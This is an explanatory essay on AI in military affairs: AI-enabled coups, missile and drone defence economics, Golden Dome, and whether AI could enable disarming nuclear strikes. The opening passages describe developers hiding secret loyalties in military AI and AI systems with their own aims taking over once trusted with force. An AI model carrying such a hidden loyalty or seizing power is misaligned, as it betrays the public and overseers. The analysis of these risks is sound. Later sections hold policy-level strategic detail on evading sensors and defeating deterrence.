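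*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power. A head of state could replace those people with machines built to obey one person. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a system that the army then adopted. A few officials or company leaders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. The plotters could subvert the existing armed forces or build a private army, and an elected leader could dismantle checks and balances from within (Wiblin 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*).

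Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an unreliable protection because soldiers often obey. Chinese troops, for example, killed at least hundreds of civilians in Beijing in June 1989. The possibility of refusal still offers some protection, since plotters can't be sure in advance who will refuse. People can also stop an army that needs them to fuel and repair its machines. But plotters may need only enough machines under their control to hold the capital for a few days, which could be possible long before a whole army is automated.

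Online comments on *AI-enabled coups* discuss how such a coup would affect the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves. One suggestion was that a successful coup would at least be evidence that AI systems obey people, since they gave power to the person who asked for it. The reply was that anyone attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with force and could not easily use people to keep them in check, which would make it much easier for systems with their own aims to take over.

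To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best models with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own AI use, oversee leading AI developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if the loyal machines could stop the disloyal ones. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its system. If a coup needs all three suppliers' machines, the risk falls from 5 per cent with one supplier to about 0.01 per cent. If any one supplier's machines are enough to take the capital, the risk rises to about 14 per cent.

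Robots designed to reject unlawful orders could also be better than soldiers at refusing them, since they would not fear punishment. But it is hard to decide who should set the limits. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations after signing contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded. A government has good reason not to let a private supplier decide which orders its army can carry out, but a plotter would want machines that obey every order. Limits set by law would avoid both problems if someone outside the chain of command could check that the machines followed them.

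## Automated defences against missiles and drones

Militaries have been most willing to automate shooting down incoming weapons, because it leaves people the least time to think. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at approaching missiles without a human order. AI extends this automation to cheaper weapons and to more targets at once. If AI also made a good defence against nuclear missiles possible, it could weaken the threat of retaliation that deterrence depends on.

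### From detection to interception

Defences against drones and against intercontinental missiles go through the same steps:

1. Detect: a radar, camera, microphone or infrared satellite picks up an object.
2. Track: software joins successive sightings into a path and predicts where the object will go.
3. Identify: software or an operator decides whether the object is a weapon, a decoy, a bird or a friendly aircraft.
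4. Assign: software or an operator chooses which interceptors to fire at which targets.
5. Intercept: the interceptor steers into the target or explodes beside it, and sensors check whether it worked.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) traces these steps in the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from intercontinental missiles. Satellites and radars would detect a North Korean launch within about a minute. The missile releases its warhead once its engines stop, and large radars track the warhead, the debris and any decoys. Software estimates which object is the warhead, and the system fires interceptors from Alaska or California towards a predicted meeting point. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" 1.4 metres long, which destroys the warhead by hitting it.

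Nobody could steer the kill vehicle by hand, because it and the warhead each travel at about 7 kilometres a second. If they meet head-on, the gap between them closes by 3.5 kilometres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react.

An officer has time to approve the launch of the interceptors, because the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. There is much less time if the defence tries to hit the missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. An interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air would have to launch within a minute of detection. Commanders would have to decide beforehand which launches to attack, and a mistake could destroy a harmless space rocket.

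Attacking in large numbers also leaves defenders less time to deal with each drone. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds by the thousand, flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour. A crew whose radar detects one 10 kilometres away has more than three minutes to respond. If 100 arrive together and ten operators share them, each operator has about 20 seconds per drone.

Assigning interceptors to targets matters most when interceptors are scarce. Israel's Iron Dome conserves them by ignoring rockets headed for empty ground. The American Physical Society cites claims that Iron Dome disables 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, but only 40 to 45 per cent of those launched at the area it defends. Both figures can be true because the system fires at only about half of the rockets launched at that area.

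### Drones against drones

In September 2025, 19 objects entered Polish airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Poland and its allies sent up advanced fighters, but Poland confirmed shooting down only three drones, with a fourth probable, according to *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, an article from AMAC, an American advocacy group that supports missile defence. The missiles these fighters fire cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, or more.

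Two months later, soldiers in Poland demonstrated a cheaper defence, an American system called Merops that fits on a pickup truck and launches a drone to destroy other drones. Operators send the interceptor towards a target, and AI helps it find and close in on that target even if jamming has cut its radio link. Ukrainian troops had already used Merops against Shahed drones.

The table gives rough cost-exchange ratios (the defender's spending divided by the attacker's), and each row assumes that the defence succeeds.

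| Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed, $35,000 | Two Patriot missiles, $8 million | 230 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | One Merops interceptor, $15,000 | 0.4 |
| Foam decoy drone, $10,000 | One Merops interceptor, $15,000 | 1.5 |
| Small piloted drone, $500 | One Merops interceptor, $15,000 | 30 |

If only half the Merops interceptors hit, shooting down a Shahed would cost $30,000, still less than the Shahed's price. MacAskill and Moorhouse's belief that drone swarms are much cheaper than protection against them therefore looks too strong for slow, long-range drones. It holds better for the small drones that do most of the killing at the front in Ukraine, where armies rely on jamming, nets and guns to stop them.

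The table also leaves out geography. Interceptor drones have a short range, so a country has to station teams along every likely route, while the attacker can choose one. Suppose a country guards a 1,000-kilometre border with a team every 10 kilometres, each with 20 interceptors, for a total of 2,000. If 200 drones crossed at a single point, they would meet only 20 to 40 interceptors and most would get through, even though the defender had spent $30 million on interceptors and the attacker $7 million on drones. Better detection would help, because teams that knew the route early could move. This is why Ukraine listens for drones with thousands of microphones.

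### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack on the United States. In May he said it would protect the country "close to 100%" within three years for $175 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*), but few if any outside experts believed him.

The Pentagon now has a narrower first aim for Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would connect existing weapons and sensors by 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). This first stage would guard against a surprise attack meant to kill or cut off the country's leaders, and against an attack by a "rogue" state such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons.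 Guetlein has also told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work in the long run, as El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports.

The Golden Dome programme has tested the command system that would link sensors to weapons. Its deputy director says the tests went very well, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few details are available. The system is needed because different armed services bought sensors and weapons that were not designed to work together. In a recent exercise, the army sent radar data good enough for aiming weapons about 14,500 kilometres by satellite, according to AMAC.

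Interceptors in orbit are the most expensive part of the Golden Dome plan. They could attack missiles in the boost phase, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) points out that the idea closely resembles Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests. Flight tests should begin in 2027 and a final test should follow in 2029, so the Pentagon could start buying in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. The first stage of the plan will therefore not include them.

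The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost of his own programme at $185 billion over 10 years. The two estimates cover different systems and periods, and the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on its plans. Senators want an independent estimate within 90 days of their spending bill passing.

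Most of the $1.2 trillion would pay for 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at once, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* explains. Firing two interceptors at each missile takes 20, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so about 390 must be in orbit for every one within reach of the launch site. Air resistance drags each satellite down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take about 30,000, at an average of $22 million each. Without this layer the total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), which quotes Guetlein telling lawmakers that the Pentagon will not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors if it can't do so affordably.

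Cost and low missile stocks could also delay Golden Dome. Army Times' *Trump's Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the war with Iran used up many of the Patriot and THAAD missiles that the shield would need. THAAD defends against shorter-range missiles.

Even at full cost, the budget office's version would not stop a large attack, since Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have. Physicists doubt that it would stop even a small attack. The American Physical Society considered only an attack by one to ten North Korean missiles and concluded that American capabilities were low and would probably stay low for 15 years. The existing interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Those tests were scripted, the successful ones took place when the target was sunlit, and none involved several missiles at once.

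The physicists assumed that research would continue at its usual pace, so much faster research could shorten the 15 years. It would help least with the problem they consider hardest, which is telling warheads from decoys that an enemy has designed in secret.

### The arithmetic of a leaky shield

Suppose a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. If *n* warheads arrive, the expected number of hits is 0.01 × *n*, and the chance that none gets through is 0.99^*n*.

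| Warheads arriving | Expected hits | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% |

A shield threatens a rival most when it is combined with a first strike. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, and its enemy can destroy 98 per cent of them on the ground and has a shield that stops 99 per cent of those launched. If the enemy relied only on a first strike, it would have to expect 20 explosions on its territory. If it relied only on the shield, it would have to expect 10. If it used both, it would have to expect an average of 0.2. Either measure alone would leave the enemy facing a catastrophe, but the two together might not.

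Even a much weaker shield could stop much of a retaliation by the few warheads that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors of the existing type and would fire about four at each target, enough for 11 warheads. That is about 1 per cent of a 1,000-warhead attack, but more than half of a retaliation by 20 surviving warheads and all of a retaliation by ten. A rival therefore has reason to fear even a shield that could never stop its whole arsenal, and American promises that the shield is meant for North Korea will not reassure it. The rival may build more missiles, prepare to launch at the first warning or, in the worst case, attack before the shield is finished.

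But the 82 per cent figure assumes that the strike finds almost every launcher, including submarines and missile trucks, and that the shield's failures are independent of one another. Nobody can check either assumption in advance. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw, such as an inability to recognise a new decoy, lets all 20 warheads through, the expected number of hits rises from 0.2 to about 2.2, and the chance that no warhead gets through falls to 74 per cent. Even if both assumptions hold, there is an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city, and a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

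In principle, a defence can stop 99 per cent of warheads with mediocre interceptors by firing several at each one. If each interceptor hits with probability *p* and the misses are independent, at least one of *k* interceptors hits with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the 55 per cent success rate of the American tests, six interceptors per warhead are enough. Defending against 1,000 warheads would therefore take 6,000 interceptors, which would cost $420 billion at the current $70 million each.

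A defence that can check whether each shot has worked before firing the next needs only about 1.8 shots per warhead on average. AI could help a good deal by judging hits faster. However, the existing American system has never been tested this way, and it probably cannot distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of rocket.

### The attacker's replies

Decoys make it hard to identify the warhead. In space there is no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. If each warhead travels with nine balloons, the 44 American interceptors, fired four at each object, can cover 11 objects, or about one warhead. The atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so of flight. AI could combine radar and infrared measurements better than present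 software does, but the target appears to the kill vehicle's sensors as a point of light until a few seconds before impact.

An attacker can exploit the assignment step through saturation, launching more missiles at once than the defence can engage. For the budget office's orbital layer, that means more than ten.

Manoeuvring weapons, such as hypersonic gliders, defeat tracking because their future positions are hard to predict. A glider that changes course by one degree with 1,500 kilometres left to fly arrives about 26 kilometres from the predicted point, and interceptors need fuel and time to follow it.

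An attacker can also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and it would be hard for radar to track anything behind it. Warheads can be set to explode when an interceptor comes near.

Other means of delivery avoid the shield. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and a state could fire short-range missiles from a ship near the coast. Golden Dome is supposed to cover cruise missiles too, but no missile shield would stop an underwater drone.

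Most of these countermeasures already exist, and some are cheap. American intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China had been working on them for decades. Defences have done better against weaker opponents. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, of which roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and its allies intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. That was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases, but if the missiles had been nuclear, there would have been ten or more nuclear explosions.

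### Whether AI could reverse the prices

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large lead in AI could make missile defence affordable. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival and loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents to counter each dollar the rival spends on missiles, and the rival loses.

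The example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and the ratio to 1. The essay's evidence alone supports an even smaller fall. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for free. Pimpale expects further savings because suppliers' prices also consist largely of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. This is a good argument for satellites built in small numbers, but it applies less to the cost of fuel, metal and test flights.

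The price also has to fall for only one side. If the rival's missiles became ten times cheaper too, the ratio would stay at 10. Rivals' AI models lag the best ones by months, so a lasting difference in cost would probably require one side to keep its best systems, or the factories they run, to itself.

A first strike lowers the relative cost of defence, even without AI. If the strike destroys 98 per cent of a rival's missiles, the rival must build 50 new ones to add a single survivor, which costs it $50 million at Pimpale's prices. To offset them, the other side might need 100 more attacking missiles at $1 million each and one more interceptor at $10 million, for a total of $110 million. It would then spend 2.2 times as much as its rival, compared with 10 times if it relied on interceptors alone. A country with the larger economy could afford that for a long time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie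 Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States has no such advantage over China.

Current prices are far worse for the defender than those in the example. The next American ground-based interceptor will cost more than $500 million each. The budget office's estimate for the orbital layer works out at about $74 billion over 20 years for each missile it can engage at once. If a rival's missile cost $100 million, the defender would spend about 740 times as much as the attacker, and still about 7 times as much if the layer's cost fell a hundredfold. Cheaper rockets would barely help, since launches make up less than 5 per cent of the layer's cost.

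### When both sides spend more

A cost-exchange ratio compares the costs of attack and defence at one level of spending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. In their models of land invasion and hacking, such increases help the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

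When spending is low, the defender leaves gaps, and the attacker can concentrate on one. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the end of the Maginot Line, a belt of forts that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. With enough spending, the defender covers everything.

The same happens with software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds 10, the attacker can use about 9. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. AI tools that find more flaws could therefore make computers less safe for a while and then much safer, provided programmers add new flaws more slowly than the tools find old ones.

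Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is different. They use a formula for missiles fired at a ship:

*hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)*

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles and *D* is the number of interceptors. *P* is the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. If *Q* is 1, *P* is 0.9 and both sides fire 100, about 10 missiles hit. If both fire 1,000, about 100 hit. Defenders cannot prevent this by firing a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

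If industry grew enormously, missile defence would therefore become less useful, even if attackers and defenders kept spending in the same ratio. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of the 12 million warheads that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would still let through 120,000. This favours the attacker if the target is a city or a ship, which can absorb only a few hits, but not necessarily if it is an army, because an army that has grown tenfold can absorb ten times as many.

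Swarms of defensive drones might eventually cover every approach to a target, since drones can hover, coordinate closely and attack several opponents in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". If their reasoning is right, the years in which drone numbers grow fastest could be the most dangerous. Their reasoning matters less if guns provide most of the defence. A swarm could protect one airfield more easily than the 1,000-kilometre border described above.

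Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology does much to shift the balance between offence and defence. The evidence includes a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend across centuries of invention. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear missiles, for example, have heavily favoured the attacker since the late 1950s, but none has killed anyone in war because governments feared retaliation. A missile defence that removed this fear would shift the balance, but the graph would not change until someone used the advantage.

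## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy its rival's weapons before they are fired, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles with a shield. Shields do poorly against a large attack because decoys cost far less than interceptors. AI would therefore threaten deterrence most if it helped an attacker find hidden weapons or block the order to fire them.

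Nuclear deterrence limits what even a far stronger state can do. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The political scientist James Fearon gives this example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

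In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) infer that a nuclear power that lost the AI race would lose influence abroad, because nobody would believe it would risk nuclear war over a distant territory. It could still protect its own territory unless AI let a rival disarm it.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, which bends and scatters in water. Engineers design propellers, hull coatings and machinery to make submarines quieter than the sea around them, and commercial shipping is making the sea louder. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

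Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, explains that searchers simulate many possible paths for a submarine and adjust the probability of each as new signals arrive. Searchers also have to identify what they hear. Passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably tell a missile submarine from other submarines. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and picks up the echoes, tends to do worse.

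AI could combine more kinds of evidence to find submarines. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and in some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect. Pimpale proposes large fleets of radar satellites, supplemented by satellites that shine lasers into the water. The lasers could reveal even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather.

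A satellite sighting of a submarine soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres after half an hour, and 180,000 square kilometres after a day. Pimpale therefore expects underwater drones to do the continuous tracking. If each drone could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering the world's oceans would take more than a million drones. If quieter submarines cut that range to 2 kilometres, it would take nearly 30 million. Today's underwater drones also have little endurance and can't easily report without revealing themselves.

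An attacker needs far fewer drones if it waits where submarines have to pass. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to reach the open Atlantic through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale writes that the Americans could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, while Winter-Levy says their tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Both claims can be true, because one untracked submarine is enough to retaliate. According to the Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts now suggest that groups of underwater drones could follow American missile submarines through such chokepoints.

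China is also building a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space, which Graham and Singer describe in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. In *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Horowitz (2026) said that China's wider undersea expansion aims to undermine American superiority. The network could make waters near China dangerous for foreign submarines. Extending it across the Pacific would be harder because opponents could sabotage sensors in waters China does not control.

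Navies can also make their submarines harder to find by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or building drones that imitate one. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use the new sensors and drones to protect its missile submarines from whatever is hunting them. This favours Russia and China, whose submarines generally stay close to home. Climate change may also help submarines hide. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* reports that NATO scientists found warmer surface water bends sound downwards and could sharply reduce sonar's range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

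In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to detect submarines. Only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez judges it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Faster research could achieve decades of progress in less time, but it wouldn't make seawater more transparent, and someone would still have to build and place the sensors.

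### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews can park them in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. The United States has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, partly because Americans would object to nuclear weapons on their roads.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries plenty of pictures for training recognition software. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it does not need an exact position. But it has a limited number of warheads, so narrowing that area makes an attack much more practical.

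Cheaper satellites have made it possible to photograph the same place several times a day. The French SPOT satellites, first launched in 1986, cost $200 million each to build, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites, which cost under $5 million each and together photograph a given place six times a day on average. Planet plans to expand the fleet to 30.

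Thirty photographs a day still leave gaps of 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 40 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce the area, but it remains large. Even a perfect sighting goes out of date during a missile's half-hour flight, when the launcher can move 25 kilometres. A sample research proposal from the Stanton Foundation argues that studies predicting launchers will become vulnerable have played down such gaps.

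Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, produced the most detailed model of tracking mobile missile launchers from space. MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulates fleets of radar satellites and attacks on different nuclear forces. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. That cost estimate may be too high now that satellites are cheaper. MacDonald also found that the system was vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) adds that earlier research underestimated how hard the launchers are to track because it assumed their crews would operate them badly.

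Simple measures work because radar that detects movement loses a truck when it stops, and radar that takes pictures blurs a truck that is moving. The searcher must keep switching between the two without confusing one vehicle with another. The crew can make this harder by driving under netting or alongside decoys. In wartime, the defender could also shoot down satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that drones could fill some of the gaps, but they would have to survive deep inside hostile territory.

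In 2007, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* already considered whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's mobile launchers. Li doubted that it could if the crews took fairly simple precautions, but also concluded that the launchers were not guaranteed to survive, because the United States had so many warheads. These precautions protect only launchers that have left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them without any tracking.

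### Command networks

An attacker might stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. In the United States, a network of more than 150 systems detects attacks, connects the president to advisers and transmits launch orders. These systems include early-warning satellites, radars, command bunkers and aircraft. The Modern War Institute puts the number at more than 250, presumably because it counts differently.

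AI could help locate mobile command posts, but it would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if its position is known. Winter-Levy thinks cyber attacks are the most likely way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess from outside. Even an hour's delay in the command network might give an attacker time to destroy launchers that would otherwise have escaped.

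Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, with separate systems running on different software and frequencies. An attacker would have to stay inside them unnoticed for a long time, and a victim who discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, so it would have to build a copy from incomplete intelligence.

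The surge in newly found software flaws during 2026 makes Winter-Levy's worry more serious. So do the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography, though nothing public connects those weaknesses to nuclear command. Fearon suggests separating nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. Printed codes now look like a sensible precaution, because a mathematical discovery cannot reveal a random number that exists only on paper. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons themselves are old technology and are not on a network, so an attacker cannot hack them directly.

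Fetter and Sankaran expect large fleets of small satellites to help defenders as well. An attacker could blind a state that relied on a few early-warning satellites much more easily than one that relied on hundreds.

Destroying a government or cutting off its communications may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions for its commander if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain if an attack cuts off the leadership. These arrangements make attacking the command network much less useful, but they also give more people or machines the power to start a nuclear war.

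### The certainty an attacker needs

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at the first attempt. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, chance of destroying all ten. The attacker's odds depend heavily on how many submarines are at sea, since those in port are easy targets.

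| Chance of destroying each submarine | All three, if three are at sea | All ten, if ten are at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, while the existing American interceptors could engage about 11. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance of missing one submarine therefore still faces a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. It must also destroy the launchers and silos. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying all the weapons of each type, its chance of complete success would be 73 per cent.

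These calculations assume that failures are independent, but one mistake could affect the whole strike. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the entire search method fails, perhaps because it has been following decoys. If the method works, each submarine has a 99 per cent chance of being found and destroyed. Each submarine's overall chance of survival is still about 5 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 87 per cent. There is also a 4 per cent chance that all ten survive, an outcome that is practically impossible if failures are independent.

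Linked failures can therefore make a disarming strike look more attractive while exposing the attacker to a much worse outcome. Defenders have a strong incentive to cause such failures with decoys that fool all the sensors in the same way. The attacker can't estimate the risk well because it can't rehearse a strike on its rival's real forces.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to undo deterrence. Most academics who study deterrence think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable. Losing fewer cities is plainly better,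 but a president would still need an extraordinary reason to choose a war that might destroy two American cities.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived because defeating it is too expensive, not physically impossible. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in hardware costs for the mid-2030s, which could let one state pay at once for all six things Pimpale says it would need.

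| Requirement | What cheaper engineering might provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Faster-arriving missiles, interference with warning systems | The victim can raise its alert level |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones | Continuous tracking, decoys |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Tunnels, netting, decoys |
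| Destroy silos | More accurate missiles | Silos can fire fastest |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Decoys, cost |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Accurate warheads with small explosions | Leaders must trust the low death estimates |

"Launch on warning" means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Pimpale thinks there may not be time for this, because missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Accurate weapons could also weaken the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance of governments to use nuclear weapons, by cutting the deaths from a strike on silos from millions to tens of thousands.

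Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest case for an attacker, because most weapons sit at known locations and only a few submarines are at sea. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt one. An attacker would have to consider its victim's allies, since Britain and France might retaliate for an attack on the United States. Pimpale estimates that a state could build the necessary systems two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

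Pimpale makes the fairly modest assumption that AI systems will be able to do most programming and routine office work by the mid-2030s. The leading developers have already come close on programming. The hardware is much further away. Pimpale mentions about 100,000 orbiting interceptors, which would cost roughly $440 billion a year to keep in place at the Congressional Budget Office's price per interceptor. A tenfold drop in price would reduce that to $44 billion, which the United States or China could afford, so the plan depends on getting nearly all of the forecast savings.

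To undo deterrence, a state would also need a lasting lead in AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If a state needs two to five years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors, a rival seven months behind would have similar design tools long before it finished. Pimpale expects the lead to widen once AI systems improve their successors and governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. That could happen, but the argument fails without this additional assumption.

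### Fearon's and Geist's replies

Fearon accepts that AI could improve a first strike, but doubts that it could make an attacker confident of success. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody had tried before. If a strike had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. With 10,000 steps, the figure would be only 37 per cent. Planners could add backups for many steps, so the real odds might be better, but they would not know by how much.

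Some information is also unavailable to any AI, however intelligent. Fearon points out that if a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, no system can predict the choice beforehand. A submarine commander could choose a patrol route in the same way.

A frightened state could also change its forces. Fearon suggests keeping bombers in the air, hiding weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into the rival's territory in advance. Missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. Some of these ideas are reckless, and smuggling weapons would greatly increase the danger of theft or accident. But they show that getting better at finding today's weapons would not be enough to undo deterrence.

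Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a related argument in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Fearon summarises. Geist thinks a disarming strike may be beyond any computer because data from many sensors is so difficult to combine, a problem other RAND researchers raised about ordinary battles. One difficulty is working out which sightings belong to the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the sightings, and with 20 objects there are about 6 × 10^36. As well as wasting warheads, each decoy therefore multiplies the possible explanations of the data.

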